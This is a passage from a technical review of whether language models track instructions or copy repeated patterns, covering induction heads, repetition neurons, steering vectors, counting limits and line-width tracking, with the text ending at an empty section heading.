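A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a learner considers two rules, that the instruction still holds and that the pattern has replaced it. Each scripted reply is r times as probable under the second rule as under the first. The value of r need not be enormous, because an assistant might make mistakes even while the instruction holds. After N scripted replies, the log-odds in favour of the instruction are

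L(N) = L₀ − N ln r

where L₀ is the logarithm of the odds at the start. A positive value favours the instruction and a negative value favours the pattern. For a learner that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the instruction, and for r = 3, the odds fall by a factor of three with each reply.

| Scripted replies | Odds in favour of the instruction | Probability that it still holds |
|---|---|---|
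| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| 4 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.1 to 1 | 12% |

This learner switches at the fifth reply. A model that always wrote the more probable answer would follow the instruction through the fourth reply and never afterwards. It would seem to suddenly stop following instructions, even though the learner gives every reply the same weight.

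But a copying mechanism can produce exactly the same curve. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token, and when there are only two candidates, the log-odds between them equal the difference between their scores. If every earlier "EU" adds a fixed amount k to the score for "EU", the log-odds in favour of "USA" are L₀ − kN. The two equations are identical when k = ln r, so a plot of obedience against N can't distinguish the two explanations, however well the curve fits.

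Under this model, one of the results above looks odd for a learner. GPT-5.2 dropped to 50% or less after one scripted reply when the outputs were fixed, but only after 43 when they varied. If the starting odds were 99 to 1 in both cases, r would have to be at least 99 for a fixed reply and only about 1.1 for a varied one. It isn't obvious why one "EU" should be such strong evidence of what the user wants when one French translation is almost none. Different starting odds could account for some of this, since an instruction to answer "USA" to everything is already strange. Copying explains the difference more easily, because a copying mechanism can reuse more of the earlier text when the replies are identical.

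### Models of belief fitted to language models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted an equation of this kind to real behaviour in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas that the model doesn't normally adopt, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would say a given statement, each with the answer that fitted the persona. The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to the persona's answer to a new question.

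They also added a steering vector for the persona to the model's activations, at various strengths m. Their equation for the log-odds in favour of the persona is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, a is the effect of steering and γ is the weight of the examples. When α is between 0 and 1, each example counts for less than the one before. With α = 0.5 and the same starting odds and weight as in the example above, this would delay the switch from the fifth reply to the 18th.

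The equation fitted very well. Bigelow and colleagues estimated its four parameters from some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others, and the correlation with the observed probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona should take over:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The predicted switch points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Steering shifted the whole curve, so steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed. The researchers interpret steering as changing the model's prior belief, and examples as evidence that updates it.

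This is better evidence for a latent rule than a repeated "EU", because the model had to respond to the content of each new statement. Half of the statements called for "Yes" and half for "No", so it could not have succeeded by repeating one answer. Similar results on a task with swapped sentiment labels also go beyond repeating a word, because the model had to learn from examples which label now went with which meaning.

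Still, the fit doesn't establish that the model computes beliefs. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters is flexible, and a mechanism that copied answers from similar statements could also follow it. The main analysis also infers belief from the answers and assumes that examples and steering act on the same internal direction. Steering had no clear effect in at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Finally, these experiments set examples against the model's default character rather than an explicit instruction. Fitting the equation to the conflict Camassa and Shiller tested would require the underlying probabilities, but they report only how often each answer occurred.

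### Data that could distinguish inference from copying

The two explanations make different predictions if one changes what the replies are evidence of, while leaving the replies themselves alone.

| Change to the conversation | A learner inferring the rule | A mechanism copying earlier outputs |
|---|---|---|
| State that the replies were scripted | Mostly ignores them | Follows them as before |
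| Repeat one exchange word for word instead of adding new ones | Gains little new evidence | Comes under growing pressure |
| Vary the replies but keep the rule behind them | Switches about as soon | Switches later |
| Choose a final question for which the pattern's rule gives a word not yet used | Writes the new word | Has nothing to copy |

The test with the warning comes closest to the first row, and five of the six models moved in the direction that inference predicts, though none of the five obeyed every time. The warning also repeated the instruction, which could help even if the models didn't reason about where the replies came from. A fair comparison would use an opening message of the same length that repeats the instruction but doesn't mention scripting.

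In the third row, most models switched to the pattern later when the replies varied, which favours copying. In the fourth, models that switched to the pattern in the translation tasks had to translate a question they had not seen before, which copying whole replies can't produce. A tendency to continue in the language of the conversation could produce it, but that would reflect a regularity of the text more than a conclusion about the user.

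Another, simpler explanation is that models favour whatever came last. The instruction always came at the start of these conversations, and the pattern came after it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested how newer models, including Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, handle two conflicting instructions. When it placed the instructions inside realistic text, the later one won more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. These conflicts were between two instructions rather than between an instruction and a pattern, but a preference for later text could affect both.

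Most models obeyed the instruction more often with the longer, varied replies, even though these put more text between the instruction and the final question. Distance from the instruction therefore can't be the whole explanation. Replacing the contrary replies with harmless filler would measure the effect of distance directly.

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that context changes the effect of a repeated word, though it tests a smaller conflict. Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, across 870 ordered word pairs. After an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", for instance, the model would tend to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Across all pairs, the average probability of the substituted word rose from 0% to 59%.

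They then placed a single sentence between the instruction and the text to complete. "The letter eats crumbs" had little effect without an instruction or after the instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", which the sentence supports. After the opposite instruction, to read "mouse" as "letter", it made "letter" much more probable and "mouse" much less probable. A mechanism that only promoted recently used words would have favoured "letter" in all three cases. In another condition, a sentence containing "mouse" made "mouse" less probable.

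So the effect of the sentence depended on how it related to the instruction, which is closer to inference than to copying. But Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only one model, and a single sentence is very different from 50 identical replies. Copying might be weak after one occurrence but become overwhelming after many.

Behaviour alone may not settle this. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines the internals of models that must infer a rule from examples, some of which contradict it. It links different attention heads to two phases, one in which the conflict arises and one in which the model resolves it. If the same division exists when an instruction contradicts a repeated pattern, a model could represent both rules and fail only in the second phase.

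### Why the A/B prompt is a harder case to excuse

In the A/B prompt, unlike in the scripted conversations, the earlier text doesn't contradict the instruction. "Alternate" and "alternate, but end unexpectedly" both call for A, B, A, B, A. Each of these symbols has the same probability under both rules, so r is 1, ln r is 0, and the log-odds stay at L₀ however long the sequence gets. A learner that had understood the instruction would have no reason to give it up at the sixth symbol.

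Sensible updating about what the user wants therefore can't explain PaLM's near-zero scores. The model may have failed to work out what "unexpectedly" required or to keep count of the symbols. PaLM is also a base model, so it may have given the instruction little weight. Any of these would explain why PaLM didn't reliably choose A, but its near-total preference for B also requires a mechanism that favours B. The usual candidate is the induction head.

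## The internal machinery of repetition and how instructions act on it

An induction head continues A, B, A, B, A with B because B has followed A each time so far. In the simplest version, two attention heads in successive layers produce this behaviour:

1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the vector of the next token. The vector at each B now records that an A came before it.
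2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final A searches for earlier tokens whose vectors record a preceding A. It finds both Bs.
3. The head copies the identity of those tokens into the residual stream at the final A, which makes B more probable as the next token.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls this "match-then-copy" behaviour and finds several attention heads that do it in the small version of GPT-2. The procedure is abstract in a limited sense, because it works equally well for letters, colours or nonsense words, but it doesn't use the word "unexpectedly" at any step.

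Real prompts are slightly harder. If the text is "A, B, A, B, A," the last token is a comma, and both A and B have followed a comma twice. Matching only the last token would support A and B equally, so the head must also use the letter before the comma.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that "induction head" has two definitions. One is the mechanism above, which researchers worked out in tiny models. The other is a pattern of attention on repeated random tokens, which researchers usually use to identify induction heads in large models. A head can fit the second definition without working exactly like the first. Such heads also differ from one another. When Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times, one head attended mainly to the previous repetition, while another in the same layer attended about equally to all the repetitions.

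A head's attention weights always sum to one, so a head that already attends only to earlier copies can't contribute more to the score for "EU" when another copy appears. In the copying explanation of long conflicts, each scripted reply adds a fixed amount to that score. This steady growth would have to come from heads that can still shift attention to the copies, or from other components.

### Loops with and without a pattern to copy

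Models also repeat themselves when the prompt contains no repetition. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared this with repetition copied from the prompt, using Pythia-1.4B, a base model. They gave it the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. About 82% of these prompts led to a loop. They then put two copies of each looping passage in a new prompt. Both kinds of prompt led to the same repeated text, but only the second kind contained a pattern to copy.

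After the ordinary prompts, the model assigned high probabilities to the looping text from the first cycle. With the copied passages, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply. How Mahaut and Franzon selected prompts may explain part of this difference. They kept only the ordinary prompts that caused loops, but the copied-passage condition started with a single copy of a passage that they hadn't selected in this way.

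They also estimated whether each attention head favoured the token that continued the loop or the most likely alternative. With copied passages, a few heads strongly favoured the loop, most had almost no effect, and some favoured the alternative more strongly with each cycle. After ordinary prompts, most heads favoured the loop to some degree and none strongly favoured the alternative.

These results suggest that copying a pattern relies on a small dedicated circuit and that spontaneous looping doesn't. The separation isn't complete, though, because two heads favoured the loop in both conditions. After ordinary prompts, their contribution jumped at the second cycle, when there was enough repeated text to copy. A loop that starts for some other reason may therefore continue partly through copying. In the smallest Pythia model, the same two heads dominated in both conditions. Mahaut and Franzon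 didn't switch any heads off, so their results show which heads favour a loop but not which ones are necessary for it.

If repetition has two sources, the instruction "do not repeat yourself" may have to counteract both. Weakening the induction heads could stop a model from copying an earlier sentence but fail to prevent the first cycle of a spontaneous loop.

### Switching off heads and neurons

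In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) switched off components of the model (ablation). They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons. A neuron here is a single unit in the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately.

Some neurons become more active when a model starts to repeat itself. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared their locations with those of induction heads in three models and found that the two partly coincide. Doan and colleagues identified such neurons from 1,000 repetitive texts that the model had written. For each neuron, they computed

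Δ = mean activation in the 30 tokens after repetition began − mean activation in the 30 tokens before

and selected the neurons with the largest Δ. They then tested what these neurons do in a different task. The model read ten labelled sequences and had to label another. In one version, sequences like X H X H had the label "Foo" and sequences without a pattern, like Z E W F, had the label "Bar". The first is the same pattern as A, B, A, B.

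The table shows how ablation changed the percentage of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly, in percentage points.

| Pattern | 250 middle-layer neurons | 250 late-layer neurons | 31 induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| X H X H | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
| V D D D | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| X B V B X | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| A fruit, then an animal | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| A vegetable, then a vehicle | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

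One passage in the paper attributes the collapse to the loss of three heads, but the tables refer to 3% of the heads, which is 31. Ablating those heads and the late neurons together reduced correct labels on patterned sequences by over 90% in three of the five tasks.

These figures overstate how much the model lost. Without the induction heads, its accuracy on unpatterned sequences rose by 3 to 38 points, so part of the change was a shift towards answering "Bar". Half of the sequences had a pattern, so overall accuracy fell by about 19 to 31 points, which is still a large effect for 31 heads.

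Doan and colleagues also took 100 texts in which the model normally began to repeat itself and ablated components at that point. Ablating late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%. Ablating 3% of the heads reduced it sharply, but repetition increased again when they removed more. Removing random heads also helped somewhat. These loops were spontaneous, so this fits Mahaut and Franzon's finding that many heads each contribute a little to such loops.

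Ablating the middle-layer neurons reduced repetition but barely affected the labelling tasks, so a model can become less prone to loops and still recognise a pattern in its examples. An instruction not to repeat would ideally have the same effect.

The late-layer neurons affect more than repetition. When the model translated from Czech into English with only a short instruction, ablating these neurons lowered its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 12 points, while ablating the middle-layer neurons lowered it by less than one. Some of the reduction in looping after late-layer ablation may therefore be a side effect of general damage to the model. Because every labelling prompt contained the same instruction, the experiments don't show whether an instruction can change what any of these components do.

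### Why a model told to repeat a word stops

When asked to repeat one word many times, several models eventually produce unrelated text, even though the instruction and the pattern both favor repeating the word. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace this to the way models identify the first token of a text.

The first token normally receives far more attention than its content warrants, an effect researchers call an attention sink and think helps models write fluently. In LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer give more attention to earlier tokens than to the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it attends to itself, and the result marks it as first. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this mark by adding very large values to the token's activation, which then attracts attention in later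 layers.

A long run of one word can produce the same mark. The output of an attention head at a token is a weighted average of vectors vⱼ from the tokens it attends to:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where the weights aⱼ sum to 1

In the first layer, every copy of a word has the same vector v. If the text consists only of copies, the attention output is v whatever the attention weights are, the same as for a single copy at the start. Information about position doesn't change this, because in these models it affects the attention weights, not the vectors.

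A real prompt also has some text before the repetitions, including the instruction. If that text receives a total weight of ε and has an average vector of p, then

output = (1 − ε)v + εp

If attention were spread evenly, a ten-token instruction followed by 1,000 copies of a word would receive about 1% of the weight. Yona and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of copies grows without limit, the model's final state at the last copy converges to the state it would have if it had read only a single copy of the word, with no trace of the instruction. The proof doesn't establish how quickly this happens, and a head that attends strongly to the instruction could preserve its influence through many copies.

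The false mark appeared after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Zeroing the neurons that respond to the mark made the unusually large activations much smaller. Yona and colleagues also prevented one such neuron from responding to repeated words. They give an example in which the altered model keeps repeating the word, but don't report how often this works. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points.

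The explanation is incomplete even for LLaMA-2, in which some words, such as "dust", never produce a sink no matter how often they occur. The details of the first layer were also specific to that model. Still, the result shows that a model can fail to repeat a word as instructed for reasons unrelated to whether it represented the instruction at the start, so failure after 1,000 words is poor evidence about what the model was doing at the tenth word.

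### Keeping count

An instruction to write a word 40 times requires far fewer repetitions than it takes to create a false sink, so a model that stops at 37 has more likely miscounted than formed such a sink. The instruction is a good test of tracking because the text after 39 copies differs from the text after 40 only in length. To stop at the right place, the model needs a state that changes with every copy.

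In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), Dai and Fan tested a related ability by asking 126 model variants to count the items in a list such as "a, a, a, a". They lengthened the list until the average error reached 5% of its length, so answers could pass without being exact. Every variant had a limit. Answers were usually accurate below it, then suddenly became very wrong, often jumping to round numbers such as 500. Models that reasoned before answering used several times as many tokens but gained little.

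Dai and Fan found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that closely tracked the count until the model's answers went wrong, which first happened at 27 items. Replacing the activations at the repeated items with those from a list of another length changed the model's answer, most strongly in the middle layers. Later, correcting the activations along the same direction didn't reliably fix failed counts, so the count must depend on more than that direction.

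Dai and Fan interpret the limit as evidence that models only appear to follow the rule by using a finite set of internal states, and they compare this to counting on fingers. But someone who counts on their fingers is still counting, up to ten. Within its range, Gemma has a state that each new item updates and that affects the answer, which is much of what tracking requires. There is mixed evidence on whether different surface forms share this state. Changing the repeated letter or the separator moved the limit in several models. In Gemma, it also changed which features carried the count, although some broader directions stayed the same.

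About 5% of outputs (501 of 9,797) contained no valid single number, even though the prompt asked for one. Dai and Fan suggest that losing count also weakens control over the format. Most answers kept the format, including many with numbers that were far off, so counting and format control must be at least partly separate.

Dai and Fan had models count items that were already in the prompt. They didn't test whether a model can count its own output and compare the total with a target at every step, as it must to write a word 40 times. If the ability carries over, the counting in the A/B prompt should be easy, since it only goes up to six.

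### A head that opposes copying

A model could obey "do not repeat" by copying less or by opposing the copying more strongly. Some models develop a component that opposes copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed its development in Pythia base models, which completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" without being given any instruction. The right continuation is Mary, the name that has occurred only once.

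Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. The version with 160 million parameters got worse at choosing between the two names until, after 2,000 training steps, it was right only 31.7% of the time. It got better at predicting text in general throughout this period, and it later became very good at choosing the right name.

At the low point, a set of attention heads was already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their average outputs on sentences without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted towards the correct name. They also replaced the information that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name with information from a different name. The heads then promoted that different name, which is good evidence that they copy names and don't merely respond to repetition.

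The head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained model was barely active at this stage. It directed 0.9% of its attention to the second mention of the name, compared with 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training. Transplanting the head's final parameters into the early model raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. The fully trained model was still 78% accurate without the head's contribution, so other components must also contribute to the right answer.

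Models might score far below chance on the original A/B task for a similar reason, because they copy strongly and too little opposes the copying. This is only an analogy, because a model can learn from text to avoid repeating a name in an ordinary sentence, without any instruction. The heads that opposed looping in Mahaut and Franzon's experiment might also be copy-suppressing heads of this kind, but neither study tests this.

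### The missing link to instructions

None of these studies shows an instruction such as "do not repeat" changing the activity of induction heads, repetition neurons or a suppressing head. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) comes closest by testing whether context affects copying. Suppose a text says that Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. "France" is then a sensible ending to "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or", even though the word has already appeared. After a plain list of countries, repeating "France" would be redundant.

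Most of the 12 models Boguraev and colleagues tested repeated the country in the first case and avoided it in the second, as people tended to. Copying the activation at one mention of "France" into another sentence shifted the model's continuation towards the subject associated with that mention. The word's representation therefore included information about its context. Boguraev and colleagues also report that induction heads attended differently in the two cases, and conclude that context can engage or suppress copying.

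However, the first case also gives an induction head more to copy. The earlier sentence contains "Germany or France", so matching "Germany or" leads to "France", while the plain list contains no such phrase. The models also repeated the country more often when the earlier sentence used the same word order. Some of the apparent effect of meaning may therefore come from matching phrases.

Work on instructions to repeat something is still exploratory. Informal tests on a small Qwen model suggest that "repeat the following word" and "echo the following word" depend on some of the same attention heads. But the head with the largest effect attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. That token comes before the instruction and can't contain information about it, so it may have been acting only as an attention sink.

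Researchers have extracted function vectors from written instructions, which shows that instructions can affect later computation, but the tasks they tested didn't include avoiding repetition. A model could also comply with "do not repeat yourself" because of a general tendency to avoid repetition, like the one Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written penalty imposes, without the instruction affecting any of the components described here.

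## Instructions about style and whether the model carries them through a response

Instructions such as "be formal", "answer in French" and "use no contractions" apply to every sentence of a response. A model might comply by forming an internal state that represents the style and using it to choose each word. Alternatively, the instruction might influence only the opening, after which the model matches the style of what it has already written. A formal sentence makes another formal sentence likely even without an instruction, so continuing the pattern could account for most of the model's compliance.

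A lasting state here means activations, at the instruction's tokens or later ones, that represent the style and keep influencing the output. If the model picks up the style only from the text it has already written, it could lose access to the instruction after a sentence or two and keep writing in the same style.

The earlier part of a response gives more evidence of some instructions than of others. A single French sentence is strong evidence that the next one will be French. An instruction to use no contractions takes more text to detect, because the evidence is that contractions are missing. If an ordinary writer uses "do not" as often as "don't", each "do not" doubles the odds that the writer is avoiding contractions, and five of them raise the odds by a factor of 32. When the instruction is to end with a particular phrase, nothing earlier in the response shows what the phrase is.

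Sometimes one word is enough to set a style. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base model Olmo-3-7B answered maths problems after researchers supplied the first word of its response. Changing that word alone affected the response's length and correctness. The paper illustrates this with a response of typical length and correctness for each opening word. The "Okay" example is correct, has between 600 and 2,600 tokens and contains a checking phrase such as "wait". The "Answer" example is wrong and has at most 40 tokens. An instruction-tuned model might depend less on how its response begins.

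### Starting the response in the wrong style

One way to separate the two explanations is to give the model an instruction such as "reply formally", write the first sentence or two of its response in a casual style, and let it continue. The model should return to formal writing if a state representing the instruction persists, but stay casual if it takes its style from the response so far.

Chat models tend to write fairly formally by default, so a return to formality after a casual opening may have nothing to do with the instruction. The test therefore needs a baseline with the same casual opening and no instruction. If 70% of responses turn formal with the instruction and 60% without it, the instruction accounts for only 10 percentage points. The reverse case, a formal opening after "reply casually", is more informative because a return to casual style would go against the model's default.

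Recovery from a wrong opening would show that the instruction still affects the response, but the model might be attending to the instruction's tokens at each step. Researchers could check this by blocking attention to those tokens from the rest of the response. If the model still recovered, information about the style must have reached other tokens, such as those at the end of the prompt. The length of the wrong opening also matters, because many contrary replies can override an instruction about language or register, as they did in Camassa and Shiller's scripted conversations.

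In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with preferences instead of styles. They found questions that a model answered the same way across seven paraphrases, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. They then started the model's response with about 25 words arguing for the other option, stopped mid-sentence, and recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference. Separately, they asked the model whether someone had inserted part of its earlier output.

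With these openings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reported the insertion but kept the inserted preference 28% of the time, and returned to its own preference without reporting the insertion 12% of the time. When asked the standard question about insertion, it detected at most 35% of the edits that opposed its preferences, so these figures imply that it returned to its own preference in fewer than one case in five. When the researchers altered its reasoning instead of its answer, it returned to its own preference 48.6% of the time. A supplied opening therefore strongly influences the rest of the response, although a preference from training may not behave like an instruction in the prompt.

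In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. In a sample transcript in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a model also cites style when judging whether an opening is its own, calling one sentence "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". This complicates the style test, because a model that abandons a casual opening might therefore be reacting to text that seems foreign, without using the instruction. Researchers could reduce this problem by taking the wrong-style opening from the same model's response to the opposite instruction.

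### Adding an instruction as a vector

Stolfo and colleagues built each steering vector from the last token of the prompt, so the vectors show how much information about a style is available before the response begins. The researchers tested Phi-3 Mini, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B, all instruction-tuned models with between two and nine billion parameters.

In Phi-3, the instruction to answer in Urdu strongly affected the activations. Two unrelated requests with this instruction had more similar activations than the same request with and without it. An instruction to put the response in quotation marks had a weaker effect.

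The vectors also encode associated words. When the researchers passed the vectors through the model's final output step, the German vector favoured common German words such as "die", and the JSON vector favoured an opening curly bracket. The Urdu vector favoured "Islam" and "Pakistan", which relate more to the setting where people use Urdu than to writing in it.

The format vectors raised compliance even without a written instruction. With a written instruction, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time before steering. Steering noticeably helped two of them, though the gain was statistically significant only for Phi-3. For writing entirely in lower case or capitals, the vector alone worked better than the written instruction in Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma. Steering failed on instructions to end with a particular sentence, probably because the vector was an average over prompts that each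 specified a different sentence.

For length, Stolfo and colleagues computed a single vector from requests such as "Be concise" and added it at different strengths. The effect on one request to Phi-3, for a film plot involving dreams, fist fights and superpowers, was large:

| Strength of the vector | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
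| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The same vector at strength 20 also improved compliance with written limits of one, two, three, four and five sentences. The vector contained no particular limit, so the model can't have used it to detect when it had reached three sentences. The vector made responses shorter in general, which makes any upper limit easier to meet.

A vector for including a word worked as expected, even when it came from only 20 prompts, but a vector for excluding a word made that word more likely. The activations apparently represented the forbidden word more strongly than the prohibition, at least in a form that directly affects the output. To exclude a word, the researchers instead subtracted the vector for including it. When they asked Phi-3 for the steps of a procedure without the word "step", it normally wrote "By following these steps", but with the subtraction it wrote "By following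 this comprehensive guide".

A system with a clean representation of "do not use this word" should not need this workaround. But the model might represent the prohibition elsewhere, or in a form that simple addition doesn't reproduce.

### Combined vectors, base models and the cost to quality

Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 towards two instructions at once. They paired an instruction about format with one about length, and an instruction to use lower case with one to exclude a word. They added the two vectors at different layers because earlier research had little success merging several vectors into one. Compliance with both instructions improved in each pairing. This fits the view that instructions have partly separate representations, although the researchers expect problems when instructions conflict.

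Vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 also worked in the base versions. In the two-billion-parameter model, the tuned version's vectors improved the base version's compliance with format instructions more than its own vectors did, both with and without written instructions. In the nine-billion-parameter model, the tuned version's vector for conciseness shortened the base version's responses. This matches what Davidson and colleagues found in several base models with vectors for word-to-word tasks.

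To measure side effects, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about the quality of an answer to each request. The quality score was the share of questions that GPT-4o answered "yes". Using format vectors without a written instruction lowered quality about as much as adding the written instruction did. For word instructions, the largest average drop was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

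Some individual failures were much worse. With the vector for capitals, Phi-3 began to alternate between two sentences about a villain's redemption, and its score fell from 1 to 0.4. In another response it listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the 13 colonies, and the score fell from 0.8 to 0. Steering more strongly against a word improved compliance but gradually lowered quality.

None of this shows that the model carries a style through a response by itself. The researchers added the vector at every token, partly because models tend to drift from instructions as they write more, so the intervention kept the style going. A more direct test would add the vector only at the last token of the prompt. If responses then stayed in lower case for 300 words, either an internal state or the text already written could be responsible, and making the response open in the wrong style would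 help to tell which. If a "no commas" vector lost its effect after a sentence while a French vector didn't, that would favour renewal from the text, since a French sentence is much better evidence of its rule than a sentence without commas.

### Language as a separate variable

There is some evidence about what information about language a model extracts from the surrounding text. In 2025, interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used features, which are components of the model's activations that a second network learns to pick out. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text. Different groups of features represented the operation (finding an opposite), the word to operate on, and the output language.

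The researchers then replaced one group at a time:

- Swapping the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym, in the right language for each prompt. The synonym features came from an English prompt.
- Swapping features for the size of "small" with features for the heat of "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- Swapping the language features changed the language of the answer but kept the operation and the word.

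Each part works with different values of the others, which is close to the role-filler independence that a fully general rule would have. The separation was less clean than the swaps alone suggest. The synonym features needed about six times their normal strength, and English acted somewhat like a default. Of the 27 features that seemed to be shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in every prompt's simplified diagram.

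The language features respond to cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text or the beginning of a French document. They detect the language of the text so far, which renewal requires. An English instruction to "answer in French" would have to overcome English cues at the first word, but the French words that followed would activate the same features on their own. This is a prediction, because the experiments didn't include an instruction to switch languages.

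Other features may act closer to the output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers changed a model's output language. A model could therefore detect a language in its early layers, represent the same content across languages in its middle layers, and express the language in its late ones.

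The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also found that when the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before the second line began, so they could not have come from that line. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting features for a different final word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The model can evidently prepare for something several words ahead, as the instruction "end unexpectedly" would require. But this result concerns the choice of a word, and it doesn't show that the model prepares a register in the same way.

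### A line width that nobody states

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also follow a formal rule that it isn't given as an instruction. Many emails, scanned articles and source files break lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to infer the width, keep track of its position in the line and start a new line when the next word won't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that the model usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

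Each line break gives evidence about the width k. If a line has L characters and the next word has w, then the line fitted but the line plus a space and that word did not:

L ≤ k < L + 1 + w

When the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, the first two lines narrow the possible line widths to two. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, and the seven-letter word "fathers" didn't fit after it, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has exactly 40 characters, which leaves only 40 and 41. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model makes this inference optimally, and they didn't establish how it combines lines of different lengths.

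The model receives tokens of varying length, with no character counts attached, so it has to estimate its position. It does so in several steps:

1. In the first layer, several attention heads use the last line break as a reference point. Each one contributes a rough estimate based on how many tokens have passed, at about four characters per token, and adjusts it for unusually long or short tokens. The sum is fairly accurate, and heads in the next layer refine it.
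2. Similar heads measure the length of each completed line and store it at the line break.
3. Other heads compare the two numbers. Each attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current position is a certain distance short of the width. Several heads with different distances together give an estimate of the characters remaining.
4. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the word the model is about to write. If the word is too long, the model predicts a line break.

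In the main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

As the count rises, the activation representing position moves along a twisting curve that lies mostly in six dimensions, rather than growing along a single direction. This keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without requiring very large values for long lines. It also lets an attention head compare position and width by rotating one curve to line up with the other.

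Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening. Removing the six-dimensional part of the activations that carries the count greatly worsened predictions where a line break was due but had little effect elsewhere. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. If a is the activation, μ₄₂ the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c the average at another count c, the new activation is

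a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

A lower character count should leave room for the word, and the substitution did change whether the model broke the line. Changing the estimate of characters remaining had a similar effect.

A third test used the symbols "@@", which mark positions in a common format for listing changes to code. Inserting them into the prose example shifted attention away from the previous line break in the heads that normally find it, and this disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only moderate effects, and the disruptive ones were mostly code symbols or delimiters. The mechanism works at every width tested, but it still relies on cues that the model learned from particular kinds of document.

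This meets most of the definition of tracking a latent rule. The model infers the width from evidence, updates its position with each token and uses both to decide what to write. It gets all of this from the text already written, so a model can renew a rule from the text and still be tracking it. If a model kept its writing formal by attending to its earlier sentences, it might be inferring the register and applying it to new content, or it might just be favouring words like the ones it had used. Starting the response in a casual style instead can't distinguish these, because either process would keep the rest casual.

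The line-break result may not extend to written instructions. Fixed-width text is common in training data, and even very small models learn to predict its line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues chose the task partly because models do it well. They didn't test whether the instruction "keep every line under 40 characters" would produce the same internal representation of line width before the model had written any lines.

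### When a style instruction fails in a long conversation

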